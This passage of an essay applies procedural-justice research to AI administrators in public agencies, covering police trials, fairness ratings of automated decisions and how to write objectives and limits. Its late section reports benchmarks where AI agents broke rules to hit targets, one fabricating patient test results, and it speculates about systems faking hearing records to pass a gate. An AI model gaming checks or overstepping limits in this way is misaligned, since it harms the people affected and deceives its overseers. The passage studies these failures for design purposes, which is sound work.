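A later American trial measured recorded crime as well as people's opinions. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, chose 40 high-crime residential streets in each of Tucson, Arizona; Cambridge, Massachusetts; and Houston, Texas. They randomly assigned half of these 120 "hot spots" to officers with procedural justice training. Telep worked on both this trial and the critique of Tyler.

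The researchers sorted 28 officers into pairs with similar backgrounds and randomly chose one from each pair for a 40-hour course. It covered the four elements of procedural justice and the history behind people's distrust of the police, and officers practised through role-play. The other officers had half a day of training on policing hot spots. Both groups then patrolled their streets for nine months.

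To see whether the course changed how officers behaved, observers rode along on 129 shifts and recorded 508 interactions with the public. They didn't know which officers had taken the course. Interviewers also surveyed residents before and after, aiming for seven on each street. The table gives the main results.

| Outcome | Source | Streets or officers with training, compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
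| Fair treatment by officers | Observers | More (*d* = 0.39) |
| Disrespect by officers | Observers | Less (*d* = 0.51) |
| Arrests | Police records | Over 60% fewer |
| Belief that the police are fair | Residents | No significant difference |
| Perceived legitimacy of the police | Residents | No significant difference |
| Belief that police harass people on the street | Residents | Lower (*d* = 0.47) |
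| Belief that police use too much force | Residents | Lower (*d* = 0.34) |
| Crime incidents during the trial | Police records | 14% fewer |
| Calls about crime during the trial | Calls from the public | 9% fewer, not significant |
| Crime incidents in the following six months | Police records | 10% fewer, not significant |

The officers were fairer and there was less recorded crime, but residents' views of police fairness and legitimacy hardly changed. In Tyler's model, residents notice that officers are fairer, see the police as more legitimate and then break the law less. There is no sign in the surveys that a change in perceived legitimacy reduced recorded crime, and Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their findings don't support the model.

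A defender of Tyler could reply that the surveys missed the change. The trained officers provided only about half to 60 per cent of the police time on their streets, so residents also dealt with officers who hadn't taken the course. Many of the people who commit crimes on a street may not live there, and others may be unlikely to answer a survey. If the trained officers won these people over, interviews with residents wouldn't show it. The theory could then still be true, but the trial would provide no evidence for it.

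The fall in crime is uncertain. Police write the incident reports, and an arrest normally produces one, so officers who make fewer arrests may also record less crime. In Cambridge, where officers made few arrests anyway, recorded incidents fell by more than average, which counts against this explanation. But calls from the public, which don't depend on whether an officer makes an arrest, fell by less, and chance could explain that fall.

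The researchers also encouraged the trained officers to build trust and reduce crime, while the other officers focused only on reducing crime. We therefore can't tell from the trial how much of the fall in arrests came from the 40 hours of training and how much came from changing the goal alone. That would be very useful to know when writing an AI administrator's objective.

The trained officers made far fewer arrests, but the trial found no sign of the rise in crime that some critics of procedural justice had predicted from a softer style of policing. This is more useful to an agency than the uncertain 14 per cent, because it suggests that the agency can treat people better and penalize them less without losing compliance. The finding needs repeating, because the trial involved only 28 officers in three cities and the pandemic disrupted the work in Houston.

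### Punishing acts that people approve of

Procedural justice concerns how an authority enforces a rule, but people also have opinions about the rule itself and about whether someone deserved a penalty for breaking it. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (Alam and Rai, 2025) reports five online experiments on how such opinions affect willingness to obey.

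In the first study, 528 Americans read about John, whom the police penalized with a $1,000 fine and 100 hours of community service for a peaceful but disruptive protest in a park. In one version he was protesting against government corruption, and in the other against laws that ban cruelty to animals. Participants then rated the police and said how much they would comply with that police department's orders, on a scale from 1 to 7.

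Participants rated the legitimacy of the police at 3.15 on average when John was protesting against corruption and 4.50 when he was defending cruelty to animals. Their willingness to comply was also lower in the corruption case (4.78 compared with 5.49). In the second experiment, the same police department announced a new closing time for the park, with a $100 penalty for staying late. Participants who had read about the corruption protest were a little less willing to obey this unrelated rule (5.48 compared with 5.93).

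Unlike these two experiments, the other three varied procedural justice. They described the police department either as widely respected for transparency and fairness or as often criticized for corruption and bias. The participants in the fourth experiment had criminal records. The fifth replaced the protest with a milder scenario in which John handed out fliers without a permit, either against littering or in favour of the freedom to litter.

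| Experiment | Participants | Legitimacy: bad reputation / good reputation | Effect of reputation on willingness to comply | Willingness to comply: sympathetic cause / unsympathetic cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 608 | 3.48 / 4.10 | None | 4.80 / 5.34 |
| 4 | 272 | 3.00 / 3.80 | Not significant | 4.31 / 5.24 |
| 5 | 517 | 3.57 / 4.29 | Not significant | 4.60 / 5.12 |

In all three experiments, a reputation for fairness made the police seem more legitimate, as Tyler would expect, but it didn't significantly increase willingness to comply in any of them. The cause John was promoting affected both legitimacy and willingness to comply.

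In the third experiment, participants who rated the legitimacy of the police one point higher were, on average, about half a point more willing to comply. The good reputation raised legitimacy by about 0.6 points. If legitimacy caused compliance at that rate, willingness to comply should have risen by about 0.3 points, but it didn't rise at all. The two answers may be linked partly because some people are better disposed towards the police, the kind of explanation Nagin and Telep warned about.

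But these experiments tested procedural justice in a weak form. Participants read a short description of a department's reputation, but had no contact with police who listened to them, explained things to them or treated them with respect. Alam and Rai acknowledge that the choice of cause was a stronger intervention than the reputation, even in the fifth experiment, so the comparison wasn't fair. The experiments also measured only what people said they would do. Someone who tells a researcher she would ignore the police may well comply when an officer is in front of her.

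Earlier work suggests that fair procedures matter more when people don't feel strongly about the decision. Alam and Rai describe a national survey in which people imagined the US Supreme Court either upholding or overturning legal abortion. Participants who were told that people had had a say saw the ruling as more legitimate only if they had no strong moral convictions about abortion. Most people presumably have no such convictions about parking permits or tax deadlines, so fair procedures might matter more there. But few people feel strongly about fliers in a park either, and in that experiment a reputation for fairness made no significant difference to compliance.

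An AI administrator could therefore damage an agency's standing by enforcing a rule exactly as written. The Western Australian cameras may do this when they catch a passenger handing a dummy to a baby. A more considerate letter is unlikely to win over people who think the passenger did nothing wrong.

### The case for fairness without a gain in compliance

The trials and experiments show that people usually like fair treatment, at least when officials deliver it well. The evidence that it makes them follow rules is much weaker, and most of it comes from people's own accounts of their behaviour or intentions. If an agency defended hearings and explanations only as a way to raise compliance, it would have a poor case for paying for them.

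Even so, Nagin and Telep argue that fair treatment has social value whatever its effect on crime, and that it should remain a priority for the police. They add that its benefits still have to be demonstrated, so police chiefs should monitor the results.

Fair treatment has some practical benefits whether or not it raises compliance. Hearings help an agency find its mistakes, which prevents wrongful penalties. Fair treatment can also spare people harm. In the three-city trial, residents of the streets with trained officers were less likely to think that the police harassed people there, which would be worth having even if crime had stayed the same.

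Other reasons concern what the agency owes each person. An administrator that takes someone's money owes her an explanation that it doesn't owe a curious stranger, because the money is hers. The explanation may anger her and may not make her more likely to obey next time, but without it she can't tell whether the demand is lawful or decide whether to appeal.

This matters in practice when a system can predict how people will react. If the system gave explanations only to increase compliance, it would give them only to the people most likely to respond. People who always pay on time and people who never pay would get a bare demand, because an explanation wouldn't change what they do, even though any of them might be the victim of a mistake. The system could also learn that inviting people to comment improves compliance whether or not anyone reads the comments. If the agency owes people fair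 treatment, inviting comments that nobody will read is deceptive.

The duty to treat people fairly can vary with what is at stake, since time spent on one claimant's hearing keeps another waiting for a decision. For a small parking fine, a short explanation and an easy way to object may be enough. Someone who could lose her home should be able to speak before the decision. The agency can take delays into account when it sets these standards and still treat people fairly when doing so won't change their behaviour.

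Fair treatment also can't justify a demand the agency shouldn't make. Thacher argues that procedural justice leaves out the most important question about police power, which is when the police should use it at all. His main example is Chicago, where police superintendent Garry McCarthy adopted procedural justice and summed it up as "It's not what you do, it's how you do it." Officers were to greet pedestrians respectfully and explain why they were stopping them, which McCarthy called "selling" the stop. Recorded street stops roughly tripled in McCarthy's first two years.

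Milwaukee's police also wanted more contact with the public, but they tried to reduce the burden on the people they stopped. The department trained officers to be respectful and told them to give warnings instead of fines or arrests where possible, and to keep intrusive searches to a minimum. Thacher's point is that the department tried to limit what officers did to people, as well as improve their manners. He doesn't claim that Milwaukee got everything right, and he notes that a later lawsuit accused its police of making unlawful stops.

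Thacher's argument implies that if researchers find a way of speaking to people that reliably makes them obey, somebody still has to decide whether it persuades or manipulates them. A person may consent to a search because the officer gave her good reasons, or because the officer's friendly manner kept her from realizing she could refuse. Both count as voluntary compliance in the data. An AI administrator that could test thousands of versions of a letter might find the one that gets the most people to pay, including people who owed nothing and would have appealed if the letter had been less reassuring.

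## Do people accept a machine as a fair authority?

Researchers have studied whether people respond to software as they do to human officials. A few have measured whether people obey a machine, and many more have asked people how fair its decisions seem. The two kinds of study give different impressions, and a low fairness rating doesn't show that anyone would disobey.

### Obeying a rule from ChatGPT

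*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) reports the most direct test of compliance, with 977 Americans recruited online. Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a "Stop" button, which saved the remaining coins. The instructions said to press the button only after a minus sign on the screen had changed to a plus. The sign changed after 12 seconds, so following this rule cost participants $1.20 of a possible $2, though they didn't know the timing in advance. Breaking the rule carried no penalty and hurt nobody.

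Half the participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half that another user of the recruitment site had. Compliance was 64.3 per cent when the rule was attributed to ChatGPT and 63.9 per cent when it was attributed to a person. Suri and colleagues had predicted that people would obey the human more. Their data ruled out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points.

Participants knew where the rule came from because they had to name its source before starting. They felt less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow user (3.9 compared with 5.7 on an 11-point scale). Feeling close to the rule setter made no clear difference to whether they followed the rule. But when participants said what they would do if a given share of other people obeyed the rule or disapproved of breaking it, each extra point of closeness went with about two percentage points more compliance, whether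 the rule setter was ChatGPT or a person.

The result shows that naming ChatGPT as the source of a rule doesn't discourage people from following it, but it is weaker evidence that they accept an AI's authority. An earlier experiment with the same coins found similar compliance whether the rule came from the experimenter, a political ally, an opponent or a stranger, so people may respond to the rule itself. Human researchers presented ChatGPT's rule, and some participants may have followed it simply because it was in the instructions.

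An AI administrator makes decisions about particular people, may take their money and may have to deal with their objections, none of which this experiment included. Suri and colleagues suggest that the source of a rule could matter more when the rule has moral or practical consequences.

Some research on robots suggests that people may respond differently to a machine's penalties than to its rules. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) reviews earlier studies of whether people obey robots. In one, by Jois and Wagner, people were less likely to comply with a punishment when a robot administered it. In another, people who had to do a tedious computer task protested more to a robot than to a human experimenter. People complied more with a robot that seemed to outrank the experimenter in one experiment, but more with a robot that claimed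 no authority in another. A robot in a laboratory is very different from a letter from the tax office, so these studies are mainly a reason not to assume that people who follow an AI's rules will also accept its fines.

### The fairness gap

People tend to rate decisions by machines as less fair than decisions by humans. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked Americans to evaluate written scenarios about bail, a prison sentence and a refund for a damaged product. They varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the person got a hearing and whether the decision was understandable. Participants thought the human proceedings were fairer, a difference Chen and colleagues call the "human-AI fairness gap".

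A hearing raised the fairness ratings of both human and AI judges. An AI judge that held a hearing seemed about as fair as a human judge who didn't, and understandable decisions could offset the gap between them in a similar way. This compares a machine using a better procedure with a person using a worse one, but the comparison is still useful for public agencies because many of their decisions currently involve no hearing. A road authority can't afford to have an official listen to every driver it fines, but software could take a statement from each of them.

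Chen and colleagues also explored why the gap exists. Participants seemed to favour human judges mainly because they expected more accurate and thorough decisions from them. Doubts about whether an AI would give people a voice or understand their point of view mattered less. If that is right, the gap should shrink once people see good evidence that a system makes fewer mistakes.

*Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023), a study that included partly automated decisions, casts doubt on this. The researchers gave 1,598 Americans descriptions of four ways to decide where to send police patrols, which pupils a school should admit and where to settle refugees. Participants rated each procedure from 1 to 7 without knowing how any case would turn out.

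| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An official who has the software's assessment and always makes her own | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| An official alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| An official who usually relies on the software | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Software alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Expected accuracy partly explained why people preferred an official who used software over an official working alone. It explained almost none of their dislike for software alone, which remained when Hermstrüwer and Langenbach compared people who expected the same accuracy. Some people may therefore object to a fully automated decision even if the agency proves that the software is usually right. The objection was mild, since the average rating for software alone was above the middle of the scale.

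People prefer the machine in some settings. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had few Black members. In another study, public employees thought algorithms were fairer than people for simple tasks and less fair for complex ones. This suggests people would more readily accept a camera that measures speed than software that decides whether a claimant had a good excuse.

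### A human with the final say

Agencies often keep an official in charge of the final decision, as in Western Australia. This works well if the goal is to make decisions seem fair. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 people that compared a human judge, an algorithm, and a human judge who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. The fairness gap between human and AI judges disappeared when a human had the final say, even if the judge barely looked at the recommendation. The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rated mixed decisions much like human ones.

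Chen and colleagues warn that this invites "human-washing", in which an official's nominal involvement makes a flawed system look legitimate. Police in the Athens pilot reportedly rejected most of the citations they reviewed. If they had approved every one unread, the public might have considered the scheme just as fair, at least until people received wrongful fines. Participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's earlier study gave lower ratings when the official usually relied on the software, so people sometimes care how much the official does. But an agency can't rely on public opinion to detect when human review has become a formality.

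### Giving reasons

Software can give every person a written explanation, and the wording makes a considerable difference. In Henning and Langenbach (2024), *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, 4,250 people in Germany read official letters with decisions about moving an asylum seeker, allocating a daycare place and admitting a student to a master's course. Each letter either had an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

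In the daycare case, the council told a mother that it couldn't offer her child a place at a bilingual centre near home. Some participants saw only the refusal. Others saw one of four explanations:

- the council had followed the applicable regulations;
- the council allocated places according to criteria such as capacity and distance from home;
- the council applied those criteria, and could have offered her a place if she had considered centres further away;
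- the council applied those criteria, and the centres she had chosen were full.

The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the fairness rating (on a scale from 1 to 7) across all three cases, compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

| Explanation | Decision by an official | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
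| What would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Why this person got this result | 0.82 | 1.22 |

People rated automated decisions at least 0.47 points lower than human ones when the letter gave no reasons or only general ones. With reasons specific to the person, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. It remained clearest in the daycare case and almost vanished in the university case. Henning and Langenbach note that some jurisdictions, including Germany, excuse agencies from giving reasons for certain automated decisions. On this evidence, that exemption lets agencies omit reasons from the decisions that benefit most from them.

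The first row of the table is less encouraging. Stating that the council followed the regulations made the refusal seem fairer, even though this would be true of any lawful decision and so gives the mother no information. Fairness ratings therefore can't show whether an explanation is any good.

The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, so every reason was true of the invented case. Real systems may be unable to give the true reason, because there is often no short explanation for a result from a model trained on thousands of examples. A language model could still write a convincing one. An agency can more easily check a statement about what would have changed the result, by changing that fact in the file and running the system again. But there may be many such statements, and some give the person nothing to act on. An applicant who is told she would have qualified if she were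 younger can't change her age, though she might have grounds to complain of discrimination.

### When people get what they want

*AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made no overall difference. The researchers told 929 Germans that an AI was dividing work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places among them and other participants. There was no AI, and each person got what they wanted in a random half of the cases. Some received no explanation, some a short list of factors, and some a technical account with a diagram of a neural network.

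Whether people got their choice mattered far more than anything else the researchers varied. Those who did thought the outcome was fairer, and they also thought better of the procedure, trusted the AI more and were more willing to accept its decisions. People also gave higher ratings when they saw the task as mechanical.

This seems to contradict the results from the German letters, where explanations mattered a great deal. One difference is that the short explanation listed the factors without saying why a particular participant had lost out. It was closest to the letter with general criteria, which helped much less than specific reasons. The participants were also reacting to their own imaginary win or loss, while the people who read the letters were judging a decision about a stranger. Someone who has just been refused a garden plot may care less about how well the refusal is explained.

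Self-interest can outweigh evidence of discrimination. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), a good result raised people's ratings of an algorithm more than a description of strong bias against particular groups lowered them.

Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied this question in real university courses in Germany, where 329 students were waiting to learn which topic they would have to work on. Some lecturers told their class that an AI would allocate the topics. Others said they would do it themselves, and paused for two or three minutes to make this believable. The same ordinary matching program allocated the topics in every class.

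The students' ratings of fairness and trust didn't depend on whether they thought a lecturer or an AI had decided their topics. The fairness data were about five times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one. Telling students that the process was fair also made no difference. Students who liked their topic rated the process as much fairer, although cheerful students may have rated both highly. The stakes were low compared with a decision that leaves someone unable to pay her rent.

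These results are awkward for agencies that enforce rules, since most people who hear from them get bad news. A system that issues fines will probably get poor ratings even if it is accurate and explains its decisions well. An agency could improve its ratings by letting more people off, including people who had endangered others.

### Ratings and behaviour

None of the rating experiments measured whether anyone obeyed. Several of the researchers cite Tyler's work to argue that automation could reduce compliance if people think it is unfair. But the weakest evidence in Tyler's theory is for the claim that perceived fairness changes behaviour, even with human officials. The coins experiment is another reason for caution, because participants felt much more distant from ChatGPT than from another person but followed its rule just as often.

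A tax office therefore can't work out from a half-point gap on a seven-point scale how many people would stop paying. Equal compliance in the coins experiment also doesn't show that people would put up with an automated fine. To find out, an agency would have to randomly assign real cases to software or an official, tell people which one handled their case, and record who paid and who appealed.

### Can a machine listen, be neutral, show respect or have motives?

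Ratings also can't establish whether a machine actually treats people fairly. The four elements of procedural justice were written with human officials in mind, and some apply to software more easily than others.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia explain that voice is valuable for two reasons. What a person says may change the decision, and inviting her to speak recognizes her as a member of the community whose view counts. Software can serve the first purpose. Suppose a claimant tells the system that she missed an interview because a hospital had kept her overnight. The system has listened in a way that helps her if it checks this and drops the penalty if it is true, but not if it only expresses sympathy and keeps the penalty. It also needs the power to change the decision or send it to someone who can.

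In 2022, Chen and colleagues doubted that machines understood language well enough for this. They cited 2017 tests in which adding irrelevant, ungrammatical phrases cut some programs' reading accuracy from over 75 per cent to 7 per cent. Today's language models follow an argument far better, so the main question now is whether the agency lets an argument affect the result.

The second purpose, recognition, is harder to serve. A writer in The Nation (2026) objects that robot judges can't reproduce the feeling of being heard because they only compute. That looks too strong, since people in the robot court experiments thought a hearing before an AI made the process fairer. But a person can feel recognized when nobody has recognized her, and actual recognition arguably has to come from someone who can give it. The agency could provide it by binding itself to answer what people say and having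 officials read at least the disputed cases.

The best case for software as a fair authority is that it can be neutral. The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato wrote in 1977 that computers would give the same result on the same facts whatever a person's race or wealth, unless someone programmed them to be biased. That exception has turned out to be large, because a system that learns from past decisions can copy the prejudice in them without anyone intending it. Even so, bias is easier to look for in software than in an official, because an agency can change only the name on a file and run it again, while an official would remember the case. But a biased system applies the same bias to everyone it deals with, so it can harm many more people than one prejudiced official can.

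Software presumably doesn't respect anyone, if respect means an attitude. But much of what people want from a respectful official is conduct, and an agency can build that into the system. The system can write plainly, avoid asking for the same document twice, and check a suspicion before it accuses anyone. Politeness is a weaker sign of respect from software than from a person, because an official has to make an effort to stay patient with a claimant and software doesn't.

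Agencies may also be tempted to make a system seem human. In one of the studies McClurg reviews, people complied more often with a robot security guard when they saw it as more human-like, although several other studies found that human-likeness made no difference. A friendly name and face might increase compliance without improving how the agency treats anyone, and could mislead people about whether they are dealing with a person.

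People usually have to guess an official's motives from her behaviour, but an agency can publish the objective it gives an AI administrator. A taxpayer could read that the system's task is to work out what she owes and collect no more than that. However, the system may learn to pursue something other than its instructions, and people still wouldn't know why the agency chose that objective. If the system's only goal were compliance, people would have good reason to distrust it even when it treated them well.

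### Judgment by someone who could stand in your place

Some critics would reject an AI judge even if it listened, was neutral and never made a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts her neighbour knows that she could one day be the defendant under the same law, a risk that a machine doesn't face. That risk gives her a reason to take the decision seriously and makes the verdict something that equals do to each other under shared rules.

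This argument would hold even if machines were accurate. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect inaccuracy to become a weaker reason for keeping human judges as the technology improves. They suggest, partly in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

Their view fits the finding that people dislike fully automated decisions even when they expect the decisions to be accurate. It fits less well with the finding that a human who barely reviews the recommendation is enough to make a decision seem fair, because that person could stand in the defendant's place but hasn't really judged the case.

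One reply is that human officials often can't trade places with the people they judge either. An immigration officer who is a citizen can't be deported, so she can never be in the applicant's position. If role reversal were essential, no citizen could fairly decide an immigration case. Defenders of role reversal might treat it as one value among several, but they would then have to say how much accuracy they would give up for it.

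Insisting on a human official could do a lot of harm. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 8 claims in 100 and software wrongly refuses 3. Requiring an official would then mean wrongly refusing five more people in every 100, for the sake of a value they may not share. Chen and colleagues quote the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who writes that judges' discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects". An agency could instead tell claimants both error rates and let them choose between the official and the software.

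Another reply is that the reciprocity comes from the rule, which also binds the people who make and enforce it. The legislators who set a speed limit and the officials who run the cameras also drive, and the cameras photograph their cars like anyone else's. That seems sufficient when applying the rule is close to measurement, but it isn't when the system has to decide whether an excuse is good enough or a penalty too harsh, because the people who wrote the rule have left that judgment to the system.

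The case for a human judge is therefore strongest where a decision involves real discretion and the person affected could lose her home or her liberty. The judge must also do more than sign off, because an official who approves a recommendation without reading the file has not imagined herself in the other person's position, even if she could end up there.

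## Writing the objective: goals, limits and the order of responses

An agency has to write down what the software should aim for, even if an official reviews its work. It can give the software a single score to maximize, or a weighted sum of several scores. It can also set a goal and forbid certain ways of reaching it. An invented case shows why the choice matters.

### A debt agency with three policies

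Suppose 100,000 people deal with an agency, and 10,000 of them owe it $500 each. The agency doesn't know which ones, so its software has to judge from incomplete records. It could follow one of three policies:

- Policy A bills everyone whose records look doubtful, 20,000 people in all. Of these, 9,000 owe the money and pay. The other 11,000 owe nothing, but 6,600 of them pay anyway, perhaps because they fear a penalty or have lost the papers that would clear them.
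- Policy B bills only the 1,000 clearest cases, of whom 990 owe the money.
- Policy C contacts 12,000 people, of whom 8,000 owe the money, and gives each of them a $40 hearing before it bills anyone. The hearings clear 3,800 of the 4,000 who owe nothing, so 200 people still get a wrongful bill.

Assume that everyone who gets a bill under B or C pays it.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
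| Bills sent | 20,000 | 1,000 | 8,200 |
| Wrongful bills | 11,000 (55%) | 10 (1%) | 200 (2.4%) |
| Money collected | $7.8m | $0.5m | $4.1m |
| Of this, rightly owed | $4.5m | $0.495m | $4.0m |
| Of this, wrongly taken | $3.3m | $0.005m | $0.1m |
| Cost of hearings | none | none | $0.48m |

If the objective is to collect as much as possible, the system will choose A, which brings in $7.8 million even though the whole population owes only $5 million. The agency's records don't distinguish the 6,600 people who paid money they didn't owe from people who complied.

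If the objective is to minimise complaints, the system will choose B, which wrongly bills only ten people but leaves nine-tenths of the debt uncollected. It will also choose B if the objective is accuracy, since 99 per cent of B's bills are right.

Counting only genuine debt doesn't solve the problem. A still ranks first, recovering $4.5 million against $4.0 million for C, because this measure doesn't penalize wrongful bills.

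### Putting a weight on harm

The agency could instead combine the things it cares about. Let *h* be the harm, in dollars, that it assigns to each dollar it wrongly takes. Then

score = money rightly recovered − cost of hearings − *h* × money wrongly taken

In millions of dollars, A scores 4.5 − 3.3*h*, B scores 0.495 − 0.005*h* and C scores 3.52 − 0.1*h*. C beats A when 3.2*h* is more than 0.98, which means each dollar wrongly taken counts as more than about 31 cents of harm. Someone who pays a dollar she doesn't owe is at least a dollar worse off, so C easily beats A. B overtakes C only if each wrongly taken dollar counts as more than about $32 of harm. The agency can therefore be very unsure about the right weight and still know that C is best.

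This wide margin depends on cheap hearings. If a hearing cost $300 instead of $40, C would never score highest. A would score highest with a weight below about 1.22, and B with any weight above that. A small change in the weight would then determine whether the agency wrongly billed 11,000 people or let off nine debtors in ten. The score also omits some harms, such as the trouble A causes the 4,400 people who refuse to pay a wrongful bill and the time C takes from the 3,800 people it clears.

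Engineers who train AI systems have the same difficulty with weights. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), a paper on robots, notes that designers often add up several rewards but have no systematic way to choose the weights. In *A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization*, Filippini (2026) writes about computing systems that must cut costs without breaking performance limits, where the learned behaviour depends critically on weights that people usually pick by hand. Filippini proposes having software learn the weights as well. That may suit a computer network, but in a public agency it would let software decide how much harm to innocent people is acceptable.

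Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026), in *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice*, argue that such trade-offs always express values. For example, when the US Environmental Protection Agency sets a pollution limit, it balances health against economic cost, often out of public view. They propose using separate AI agents to represent the groups a rule affects, and a published method to combine the groups' preferences into a recommendation to the regulator.

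The choice of method matters because a majority vote has the same weakness here as in the experiments with the AI referee. The 80,000 people who get no bill under policy A might vote for it. Hofweber and colleagues describe an alternative that gives the people worst affected more say, but they note that nobody has yet built such a system for regulation. An agency can already follow the more modest part of their advice by publishing its weights and letting people challenge them.

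### Setting limits

An agency can also refuse to trade some things off against others. *CONCUR* (2026), a paper on training AI with several rewards, describes two standard ways to do this. In constrained learning, a system maximizes one reward while keeping another within a limit. In lexicographic learning, it ranks its rewards, and a lower-ranked reward matters only when policies tie on a higher-ranked one.

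Strict priority works badly for the debt agency's main goals. If avoiding wrongful bills always comes first, the best policy is to bill nobody, and if recovering genuine debt always comes first, the best policy is A. Strict priority suits outright prohibitions better, such as the ban on penalizing someone known to be innocent.

A limit leaves the system more options. Suppose the agency tells the system that no more than 5 per cent of its bills may be wrongful. This excludes A, where 55 per cent are wrongful, but permits both B and C. The choice between them depends on the rest of the objective. The system will choose B if its goal is to minimize complaints, or if its goal is net recovery and hearings cost $300.

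The agency therefore needs a minimum level of enforcement as well, such as recovering at least half of what people owe. A recovers 90 per cent, B about 10 per cent and C 80 per cent, so only C satisfies both limits. If hearings cost $300 each, C would bring in about $95,000 less than B after costs. A legislature might reasonably accept that loss so that people who pay what they owe don't see most others get away without paying.

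Both limits are hard to measure. The agency can't calculate what share of the debt it recovers without knowing how much people owe in total, which its own bills don't show. It could estimate the total by thoroughly checking a random sample of people, as the Danish tax authority did.

If the agency counts only complaints, the 5 per cent cap has the same weakness as the withdrawal rate for the Western Australian camera fines. Under A, if only the 4,400 people who refused to pay complained, the error rate would appear to be 22 per cent instead of 55. So the agency should also check a sample of the bills people paid without objecting.

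A cap also gives the system no reason to reduce errors once it has met the limit. With 8,200 bills, a 5 per cent cap would allow 410 wrongful ones, about twice as many as C produces. The agency can deal with this by keeping the harm from wrongful bills in the score alongside the cap.

A cap on errors doesn't protect any particular person either, so the agency also needs limits that apply to each bill, such as a legal basis, enough evidence and a chance to reply. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a two-stage rule that could include such limits. An evaluator first excludes any use of AI that fails minimum standards on people's rights, however well it performs, then compares the remaining options on performance and other criteria. Ahn has not tested the proposal.

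Developers of language models also have to choose between fixed rules and judgement. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which replaced the list of principles that Lazar examined, mostly sets out considerations for the model to weigh, along with a few "hard constraints" that it must never break. Anthropic says that fixed rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable, but can work badly in unforeseen situations. A public agency has more reason than a developer to rely on fixed rules, because people need to know what the state may demand of them and courts need to be able to check those demands.

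### Whether AI systems keep to written limits

An AI system may understand a limit and break it anyway. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 40 simulated work tasks in which a performance target conflicted with legal, ethical or safety rules. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a medical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualified. One model decided, without evidence, that the other 25 patients' test results were probably "data entry errors" and replaced them with invented results that met the eligibility requirement.

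The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25 per cent for most models. In half the runs, the instructions presented the target as desirable instead of demanding it. This lowered the rate for most models, but usually not by much. If a debt agency set a collection target, its system might record hearings that never took place.

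Where the agency puts the rule also matters. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models in simulated workplaces, on tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. The rule appeared either in the user's instructions or in an internal document that the task pointed to. In some runs, Lee and colleagues also told the agent not to stop until it had finished, and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The table shows how often agents broke the rule.

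| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents under pressure to finish broke a document's rule, the text had already appeared on their screen in 98.3 per cent of cases. In 89 per cent of a sample of these violations, the agent had first written the rule down. Agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason. These figures are averages over very different models. Under the same pressure, one model broke the document's rule in 1 per cent of tasks and another in almost 90 per cent.

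An agency should therefore put its limits next to the goal in the system's instructions, rather than in a manual the system has to look up. It should also tell the system that stopping and reporting a problem is an acceptable result, because in these tests an agent could obey the rule only by leaving the work unfinished.

For the most important limits, the agency shouldn't rely on the model at all. Ahn proposes an "execution gate", separate software that blocks any action outside the boundaries people have authorized. The debt agency's gate could refuse to send a bill unless the file contained a record of a hearing. The billing system must not be able to write that record itself, or it could get past the gate the way the medical recruiter got past its screening test.

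### Responsive regulation

The example assumed that everyone billed under B and C pays. In practice some people refuse and others never open the letter, so the objective also has to cover what the system does next. The best-known answer is responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They were trying to settle a long dispute between people who thought companies obeyed only when regulators threatened them and people who thought persuasion worked.

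They proposed using both, in order. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, describes the "enforcement pyramid" that made the theory famous. The base is advice, persuasion and education, which a regulator uses most often. The next steps up are negotiation, then warning letters and administrative penalties, then civil penalties and criminal prosecution. At the top, the regulator revokes the company's licence. A regulator normally starts at the bottom and moves up a step only when the one below has failed. If the company begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down and forgives its past conduct. The AI manager in the shared-resource game learned a similar pattern of short penalties and quick forgiveness.

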